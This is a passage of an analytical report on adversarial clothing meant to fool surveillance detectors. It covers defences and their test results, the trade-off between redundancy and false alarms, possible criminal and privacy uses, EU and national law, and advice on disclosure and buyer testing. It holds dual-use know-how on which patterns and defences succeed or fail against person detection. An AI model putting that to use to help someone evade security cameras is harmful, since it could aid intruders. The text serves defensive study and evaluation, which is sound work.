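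The percentages all fit a total of 128 images, so a difference of a few points means little. The study also gives no miss rate for ordinary clothes in the same videos. But misses that would have happened in ordinary clothes are unlikely to explain the results, because the detector trained on faint noise missed only 5.5% of wearers in the clothes computed against the ordinary detector. Jedi had the best average precision of the defences in simulation against the combined clothes but came fifth of nine in the physical test, which is further evidence against relying on simulation alone.

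Nobody has reported the same test for PBCAT, and its score of 60.2 against AdvTexture may overstate its robustness. AdvTexture and the camouflage both restrict what the pattern can look like, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues let the search change every pixel of the garment. The detector trained on faint noise scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the restricted patterns but 6.0 against the unrestricted one, and PBCAT's score might drop in a similar way.

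Huang and colleagues tested whether NAPGuard notices their AdvSerial clothing. It flagged the following shares of 525 real-world images for each pattern.

| Pattern | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| T-SEA | 378 (72%) |
| AdvReal | 352 (67%) |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 133 (25%) |
| AdvTexture | 47 (9%) |
| T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | 24 (5%) |
| Naturalistic patch | 5 (1%) |
| AdvSerial | 1 (0.2%) |
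| TRDPatch | 0 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the way their software hides the seams between tiles. The high figure for AdvReal is consistent with this explanation, but a version of AdvSerial with visible seams would have been a better control. They also did not report how often NAPGuard flagged ordinary patterned clothes. The test measured only whether NAPGuard found the patterns, not whether it restored any missed detections.

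Zhang, Chang and colleagues designed a defence called ASD against both patches and garments. It uses a wavelet transform to measure local contrast at several scales. The contrast is 0 for a two-by-two block of equally bright pixels and 1 for a two-by-two checkerboard of black (0) and white (1). ASD repeats the calculation on increasingly coarse versions of the image and blurs areas where the contrast exceeds a threshold at any scale. A detector trained on faint noise then processes the result, which should help against patterns too weak for the first step to mark.

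Zhang, Chang and colleagues report that ASD's average precision under adaptive attack is more than 21 points higher than that of earlier defences. But ASD's assumption that adversarial patterns have unusually high contrast rests on a comparison with 16 random pieces of ordinary photographs. The team acknowledges that harmless objects, such as shirts with bold prints, can have similarly high contrast. A comparison with such clothing would show more clearly how many ordinary people ASD would blur.

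### Proven limits

ObjectSeeker is designed to guarantee detection whatever the patch looks like. The software draws a line across the image, covers everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. It then does the same for the other side, and repeats the process with many different lines. If a woman has a patch on her chest, some of these versions will hide the patch and leave her legs visible. If the detector finds her legs in one of them, changing the patch's design cannot affect that result, because the patch is covered. The software then combines the boxes from all versions and removes duplicates.

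The guarantee applies to one person in one image at a time. If the detector cannot recognise the woman from her legs alone, the guarantee does not cover her, although the system may still detect her. It usually does not cover someone in a full adversarial outfit either, because any version of the image that hides the whole pattern also hides nearly all of the person.

DetectorGuard, an earlier certified method, compares a conventional detector's boxes with the objects found by an image classifier built to resist patches. An object without a box suggests that something is hiding it, which can trigger an alarm. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the guarantee covers only "certified objects" and attackers within a defined threat model, and the method detects objects almost as well as leading detectors when there is no attack.

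Zheng and colleagues tested both certified methods, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3. Average precision was 69.2 with ObjectSeeker, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 87.4 with NutNet, compared with 32.2 without a defence. These figures measure performance against one attack, not the share of people with a certificate. NutNet's higher score could fall against a pattern computed to defeat it, whereas a valid certificate would still hold. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches it has to cover, and the benchmark includes no results for either certified method against three patches.

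Li and colleagues dismiss certified methods as slow and limited to tiny changes. The two works they cite for this certify against faint noise across the whole image, which is a different problem from defending against a patch.

### Re-identification, tracking and action recognition

For re-identification, Nguyen and colleagues describe a check that compares the results of several models. Each model returns the stored images most similar to the query. The software measures how similar these images are to the query, to each other and to those returned by the other models. Another network learns which combinations of these similarities indicate an attack. If one model returns images of the person in the query and another returns a group of strangers, the disagreement could raise an alarm, but it does not show which model is right.

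The other re-identification defence in their survey is metric adversarial training by Bai and colleagues, who altered the training images with their own attack on embedding distances and then retrained the model on them. Both defences have been tested only against edited image files. Training on faint noise gave detectors some protection against patches, so metric training might also help against printed clothing, but this is a guess.

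In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues knew of no defence for human tracking. *BankTweak* has since reported that adjusting a tracker's distance settings easily counters some digital attacks. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend checks that flag suspicious identity switches and broken paths, but give no test results for them. Their review is selective, so it may have missed tests of a more complete defence.

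A continuity check could flag a path that ends in the middle of a car park, far from any door or vehicle. It would also raise false alarms for many people who merely walked behind a van, and in a crowded station paths break all the time. It would miss some attacks too, because a hijacked track has no gap and a person the detector never finds has no path to check.

For action recognition, the survey describes software that looks for the sharp changes in brightness typical of a noisy patch, marks the area and fills it in from its surroundings. Its designers tested it only on edited video and only with recognisers that use optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between frames. It should do little against the flickering lamp, because adding the same amount of colour to every pixel in a frame leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged.

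### Redundancy and its cost in false alarms

Adding cameras or models can recover a missed person, but it also adds opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a detector misses 60% of people in adversarial clothing and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 clips, and the system processes 100,000 clips a day. The table shows the results for three such detectors if their errors are independent.

| Rule | Wearers missed | False alarms a day |
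|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 60% | 100 |
| Any of the three can raise the alarm | 22% | About 300 |
| At least two must agree | 65% | 0.3 |
| All three must agree | 94% | Almost none |

Requiring two detectors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses slightly more wearers than a single detector does. Letting any detector raise the alarm catches many more wearers but takes three times as much computation. The benefits would be smaller in practice because detectors' errors are not independent. For example, all three detectors may mistake a coat on a hanger for a person, or miss someone wearing a garment optimised to fool all of them.

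The physical tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues show that adding a second model helps only as long as the attacker has not computed the clothes against it or a similar model. If a system ran the ordinary Faster R-CNN beside the one trained on faint noise, and either could raise the alarm, clothes computed against the ordinary model alone would escape both in at most 5.5% of images. Clothes computed against both models and FNC would escape both in 60.9 to 64.8%.

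Overlapping cameras add a different view instead of a different model. The same clothes worked best from the front, where every defence missed the wearer in more than 80% of images. Most defences did better from the side, so a second camera at right angles to the first would sometimes detect a wearer the first missed. But the clothes covered the whole body and still hid the wearer in many side views, so the two cameras' failures would not be independent. A harmless object that looks like a person could also cause a false detection on both cameras.

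The either-sensor rule described earlier still detects the wearer if either camera does. Dela Cruz and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between the visible and thermal cameras as a warning. The dual-sensor clothing tests by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. If the two detectors failed independently, exactly one of them would miss a person in ordinary clothes in about 19% of images, and a wearer of the adversarial clothes in about 47%. A single disagreement would therefore be a poor alarm. A long run of disagreements might be more useful, but harmless causes, such as a warm background, can also persist for many frames.

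Human review can correct many of these errors, but the number of alarms makes this difficult. If 20,000 people pass a camera in a day, two of them might wear adversarial clothing. A patch finder that flags one of the two and 1% of everyone else would give the operator about 200 false alarms and one real one. At a minute each, checking them would take more than three hours per camera. Operators who see so few real alarms may start to dismiss alarms without looking.

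Ordinary clothes could cause some of these false alarms. In simulation, SAC cut Faster R-CNN's average precision from 88.5 to 48.5 when people wore clothes with a random texture, presumably because it removed the harmless pattern and part of the person. An operator could preserve the ordinary detections by also running the detector on the original image and keeping the boxes from both versions, but this would also keep the false detections from both.

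## Criminal use, privacy use and the law

Adversarial clothing gives an offender a practical way past surveillance only if four conditions hold at once. The pattern must work on the software the camera actually runs, and updates to that software must not have made it useless. It must keep working for as long as the offender is in view. It must not attract the attention of people nearby. It must also do something that a cheap mask or hood cannot.

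### Patterns against installed cameras

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed a green and pink shirt in response to new police cameras outside Kotbusser Tor, an underground station. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes holding the shirt up in front of a camera running YOLO. The box labelled "PERSON" around him disappeared, then came back when he moved the shirt away. The police do not say which software they use, and Weckert told Koebler that he could not promise the shirt would work at the station. Weckert plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. A thief who wore the shirt past the police cameras might not know afterwards whether it had worked.

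Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, has worked more closely with installed equipment in a project called noRecognition. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that he took apart the model file from cameras made by Flock Safety, whose number-plate readers operate in thousands of American communities. An attacker with a copy of the deployed model can test patterns on it directly instead of hoping they will transfer from another model, so operators cannot rely on secrecy alone.

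Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that noRecognition's best pattern made a detector taken from an installed camera miss the target in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. The confidence threshold was 0.25, a stricter test than in most of the clothing studies. However, all of these scores come from digital tests in which Swearingen simulated the printing and filming and had full access to the models. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, he showed an old Toyota covered in a pattern passing a Flock camera, reportedly without an alert. He has not published the camera's alert logs, and a pattern is easier to use on a rigid car body than on a shirt.

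In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, Swearingen says he has solved the problem of beating a single model, but he is still looking for one pattern that beats many. An offender who does not know which model a camera runs would need such a pattern. Wilmore (2026) reports in *No Recognition* that the search would have taken about seven years on his home computer, but a start-up programme supplied a machine that cut the time to three months.

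The most useful outside test is informal. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter walked past an Imou consumer security camera set to alert her phone when it detected a human. She got past without an alert in every garment she tried from two small brands, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing, but none of them fooled a second program, which recognised body poses through a webcam. The review does not report the number of attempts or a result for an ordinary bold print, so it cannot provide a success rate. It suggests that clothing anyone can buy sometimes defeats a commercial camera but fails against other software.

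### Time in view, software updates and bystanders

Getting past a camera once is easier than staying undetected throughout a break-in. Someone sneaking around in AdvSerial clothing would probably still set off an alarm that reacts to a single detection.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier worries that adversarial clothing is "mostly security theater". He argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested design may fail against the next version of the software. Harvey, who created CV Dazzle, regards technical camouflage as a stopgap for the same reason, according to Bluewin's *These clothes are meant to protect us from total surveillance*. The risk of an update matters more to somebody who wants protection every day than to an offender who needs it once. But an operator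 can update a camera without telling anyone, so the offender cannot be sure that last week's test still applies.

People notice these clothes. Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* (2026) says that Weckert sticks out "like the proverbial sore thumb" in his own shirt. Swearingen told Wilmore that he wants a scarf so ordinary that someone sitting beside the wearer would suspect nothing, but for now his designs put function before looks. The main exception is the heated T-shirt by Long and colleagues, which looks plain black until the wearer switches it on. Anyone nearby can then see the coloured pattern.

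A conspicuous shirt is less of a problem at an empty warehouse at night, but many cameras then switch to near-infrared light, in which printed colours largely disappear. An ordinary colour print therefore probably won't work in the dark, and an offender who relies on one has to act in daylight, when people can see it. Clothing designed for infrared cameras avoids this problem, but the brands described here sell mostly colour prints and knits.

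### Masks hide faces, patterns hide people

Swearingen answers the worry about crime by arguing that offenders can already wear masks. People in the security industry have made the same point for years. In a discussion that Napier (2017) began with *Article About Clothing To Specifically Defeat Facial Recognition*, John Honovich of the trade publication IPVM said that real criminals had known for decades about simple ways to hide their faces.

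Swearingen's argument mostly holds for a camera that checks faces against a watch list. A mask hides the features that the software compares, works whatever model the system runs and needs no computer. The argument fails for a perimeter alarm that uses person detection, because an intruder in a balaclava still looks like a person and should set off the alarm. A pattern that reliably suppressed the detector would let the intruder avoid the alarm, and the intruder could wear it with a mask.

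Press reports often blur the distinction between face recognition and person detection. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* presents the clothes as a way to hide from face recognition, but Weckert and the Italian brand Cap_able test their designs on YOLO, which detects people and objects without identifying anyone. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* also has facial recognition in its title, although its programme notes explain that person detection is a separate problem.

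Adversarial shirts leave the face visible, and Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that Cap_able's garments do not prevent recognition when only the wearer's face is in the picture. NtechLab, which sells face recognition, says its product works despite the clothes, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for any system that searches the whole frame for faces. Other systems detect a person first and then look for a face inside that person's box, so a shirt that defeats the first step also keeps the software from comparing the face.

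Mozilla's reporter found the reverse effect with glasses that interfere with infrared light. They stopped her phone from recognising her face but did not stop the Imou camera's human alert. A phone checks one face at arm's length, often with its own infrared light, so this is little evidence of how the glasses would work against street cameras. It does show that fooling either person detection or face recognition is no evidence of fooling the other.

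### No documented criminal case

Web and news searches in 2026 found no report of an offender using a computed pattern against a surveillance system. Such searches mostly miss court and police files, which may contain cases that no journalist has covered.

The reports that do exist describe ordinary disguises that did not depend on fooling software. In FOX 5 DC's *Suspect accused of using in-store outfit change during Prince George's County theft*, a man allegedly entered a shop in Maryland in a pale vest and glasses, changed into a black shirt and sunglasses from the racks, and left with goods worth about $700. Cameras recorded him entering, and police published the images to ask for help identifying him. iDNES.cz's *Krádež v hobbymarketu v Jihlavě, zloděj měl na hlavě blond paruku* describes a theft of tools from a Czech DIY shop by a man in a blond wig. A guard tried to stop him, and police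 said the recordings showed him very clearly in several places.

Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) examines attacks on fingerprint, face, iris and voice recognition. According to a passage from the report quoted by ASIS International, most of the weaknesses that academics report are still at the laboratory testing stage. This fits the lack of known cases, though the report is about biometrics, not hiding a body from a person detector.

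The lack of cases is fairly good evidence against widespread use. Police arrest many offenders for reasons unrelated to cameras, and if computed patterns were common, some of those people would have worn them or talked about them. Journalists would have been keen to report it. But rare, successful use would leave few traces. No alarm would sound, the recording would show someone in a bright shirt, and an officer who had never heard of adversarial clothing would have no reason to mention the print. AML Intelligence reports that Europol has urged police forces to do more to detect and document attacks on biometric systems, which suggests that existing records are incomplete. The lack of cases is also no guide to future use, since cheap garments and automated searches for patterns are both recent.

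### A silent alarm and a recorded burglary

Swearingen stresses that people wearing his clothing still appear on video, although the software does not log who walked by and when. In the Def Con demonstration, the camera also kept its recording of the car. Unless a camera records only when a detector is triggered, a pattern that defeats a live alarm still leaves investigators with footage of the offender, possibly in distinctive clothing.

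The pattern may still slow the investigation, because police increasingly use software to find the relevant minutes. Suppose they collect three hours of video from each of 20 cameras, 60 hours in all, and the software picks out four hours that contain people. If the detector missed the burglar, the clips they need are somewhere in the other 56 hours. But if a door alarm shows when the burglar entered, police can check ten minutes of video from each camera, a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes, which one officer can watch in an afternoon.

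A failure to raise a live alarm matters most when the harm is immediate or the offender does not care about being identified later. A delay of a few hours may help a thief who can flee abroad, but it helps a local shoplifter much less if their face is on the recording.

### Suspicion on the wrong person

Impersonation could direct suspicion at somebody who was never at the scene. Clothing printed with advPattern sometimes made a re-identification system return a chosen other person as the wearer's top match, but nobody appears to have reported such an attack outside a research test.

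Face recognition systems make false matches even when nobody attacks them, and these errors have led police to stop or arrest the wrong people. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software misidentified him from a poor surveillance image. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) dates the first known wrongful arrest linked to face recognition to the same year. In 2024, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, after a live system wrongly matched him to a suspect. An independent review of the London police's earlier trials could confirm only 8 of 42 matches, or 19%.

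A deliberate false match could be harder to recognise than an accidental one. Accidental matches fall on whoever looks similar, while an attacker can choose someone the police already have some reason to suspect. The same clothing can also produce the same error at several cameras. If the software has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly matching a stranger to a particular person, the chance of three independent errors pointing to that person is one in a million, so an operator might treat three matches as near-certain proof. But if one printed shirt caused all three, the errors are not independent, and the second and third matches add no evidence.

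False tracks create a similar problem within one camera's view. If the track number of a man who tried several car doors passes to a woman walking by, the log will attribute his actions to her. Anyone who watches the original video can correct this, provided the system keeps it and somebody checks it before a guard acts. Keeping the video also matters because a guilty suspect could blame a correct match on an adversarial pattern.

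Some designs are meant to produce many false detections. The Irish Times describes clothing that targets car trackers alongside Harvey's earlier attempt to overwhelm face recognition with thousands of false hits. The German brand Urban Privacy prints dozens of fake faces on its shirts. If a hundred people each wore ten printed faces, a system that accepted every printed face would have 1,100 faces to check instead of 100. The extra checks would use computing time and might produce false alerts, which would take staff away from real ones. If a printed number plate happened to match a real car, the database could also record a false sighting of that car. However, software that requires a face to be on top of a body, or a plate to be on a vehicle, could reject most of these detections.

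### People who cannot opt out

The privacy case starts from the fact that people cannot refuse to be on camera in public. Rachele Didero, who founded Cap_able, contrasts this with websites, where visitors can at least accept or reject cookies. Swearingen began his project after he considered going to a protest and wondered who might later compile a list of those present. He accepts that cameras can help when a crime happens, but objects to the tracking of identities on top of the recording, especially by private companies that can sell the data without a warrant. Weckert worries that software that detects people lying on the ground will send police to the homeless.

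According to Bluewin, Germany amended its Federal Police Act on 10 July 2026 to allow live face recognition at railway stations in situations of particular risk. A protester may have good reasons to avoid such a system, but any shirt that let her do so would work just as well for a pickpocket. Didero recalls that when she began in 2018, people thought she was designing masks for bank robbers, but that now many younger people ask her for the clothes.

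Unreliable clothing helps protesters little more than it helps offenders. One successful face match is enough to put someone on a list, so a garment that hides its wearer's body from half of the cameras gives her little protection, and none of the designs sold in 2026 has been shown to do better across many systems. Schneier mainly worries that people will mistakenly rely on them. The clothing works better as a protest, because a shirt still displays its message when it fails to fool a camera. Jennifer Bell, a fashion researcher in Nottingham, doubts that these products have been properly tested but values them as a visible sign of resistance.

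Buyers seem willing to pay for either purpose. Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak* lists Urban Privacy T-shirts from €35 and Cap_able hoodies at €620. By 4 September 2026, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 to noRecognition, which had asked for $5,000. They pledged an average of about $171 each for clothing whose published results were still from digital tests. These figures are better evidence of concern about surveillance than of the clothing's effectiveness.

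### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates those who supply and use AI systems, so it does not forbid wearing an adversarial shirt. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent serious and imminent threats such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each permitted use.

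The robustness duty in Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, explicitly including adversarial examples. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

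The duty in Article 15 applies more clearly to some surveillance tasks than to others. Face recognition against a watch list is clearly remote biometric identification. Matching people by gait or body shape probably is too, but matching them by their clothes is doubtful, because clothes are not a bodily characteristic. A detector that only reports "person" does not identify anyone, so it will often fall outside the high-risk category unless it has another listed use, such as protecting critical infrastructure. Article 15 may therefore not apply to many person detectors, although researchers have attacked person detection far more than any other surveillance task.

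Face-covering laws mostly have the opposite gap. The table shows how the wording of four of them might apply to a patterned shirt worn with the face uncovered. The last column is an interpretation, since no court appears to have ruled on a computed pattern.

| Law | What it restricts | Does it reach the shirt? |
|---|---|---|
| France, law of 11 October 2010 | Clothing intended to conceal the face in public | No |
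| Virginia's anti-mask statute | Masks, hoods and similar devices that hide much of the face to conceal identity | No |
| Germany's federal Assembly Act | Outfits at public assemblies that are suited to preventing identification and meant to do so | Possibly |
| England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 | Items that an officer reasonably believes someone wears mainly to conceal identity, where special powers are in force | Possibly |

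Several German states have replaced the federal act with their own rules. The two broader laws are more likely to cover a print designed to defeat re-identification, because it is meant to conceal who the wearer is. A print against person detection hides the wearer from software but leaves the face visible to officers. A new law against adversarial clothing would be difficult to enforce, because nobody can tell a computed pattern from an ordinary loud one by sight, and police would have to prove the wearer's intent. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, nevertheless expects that such clothing could be banned if it proved effective.

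NIST's guidance on adversarial machine learning is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It is useful here mainly as a shared vocabulary. A contract that only asks for a "robust" system is almost impossible to enforce, but a laboratory can test a requirement that specifies the attacker's aim, knowledge and access.

### What researchers should publish

The designer of the clothing against car trackers compared her work to disclosing a vulnerability, and called on people who consider such systems critical to find better ways to verify the data these systems record. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer first and allow time for a fix before publishing. This works less well for adversarial patterns, because a fix for one pattern rarely stops the next. Advance notice still makes sense when the weakness is in a particular installed product, since the operator can at least change an alarm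 rule or add a second sensor.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. The secrecy protects the clothing's effectiveness, not the public. It also prevents outsiders from checking his results, which is a serious drawback in a field where the main complaint is the lack of independent tests.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the method in general terms, the success rates with their controls, the conditions under which the pattern failed and the defences that worked. Researchers can give print-ready files, and patterns computed for a named product, to manufacturers and independent laboratories on request. Delaying the public release of these files gives operators time to respond while the pattern still works. Withholding them indefinitely would achieve little, since published patterns lose much of their effect on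 newer detectors and other people can compute new ones. Researchers should also publish negative results, because a buyer who reads only about successes will overestimate the threat.

### What buyers should test

Buyers of surveillance systems need test results for the complete product, including its cameras, compression, confidence threshold and alarm rule. Testing the detector alone on photographs leaves out most of what decides whether an alarm sounds. In the French trial of automated video analysis, missed events were hard to count in ordinary use. A staged test avoids this difficulty because the testers know exactly who walked past.

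A perfect score over 20 walks is weak evidence that a system reliably detects people wearing adversarial clothing. If the walks are independent, a system that misses 5% of wearers still has a 36% chance of detecting all 20 (0.95²⁰). With 60 walks, that chance falls to 4.6%. Repeated walks by one person in one shirt are not independent, so the test needs several people, garments, routes and times of day, including after dark with the infrared lamps on.

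The test should also include ordinary clothes as a baseline, and random bold prints the same size as the adversarial patterns to check whether a defence raises false alarms about harmless shirts. At least some of the adversarial patterns should be new to the supplier, and the testers should compute some of them specifically to defeat the supplier's defence. The contract can require the supplier to repeat a smaller version of the test after each software update, since an update may remove a weakness or introduce one.

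Other requirements cover software errors. Cameras should record even when the software detects nothing, and an operator should compare the images before anyone acts on a match. Logs should keep the original video, the match score and the software version so that a suspect can have an expert examine the match.
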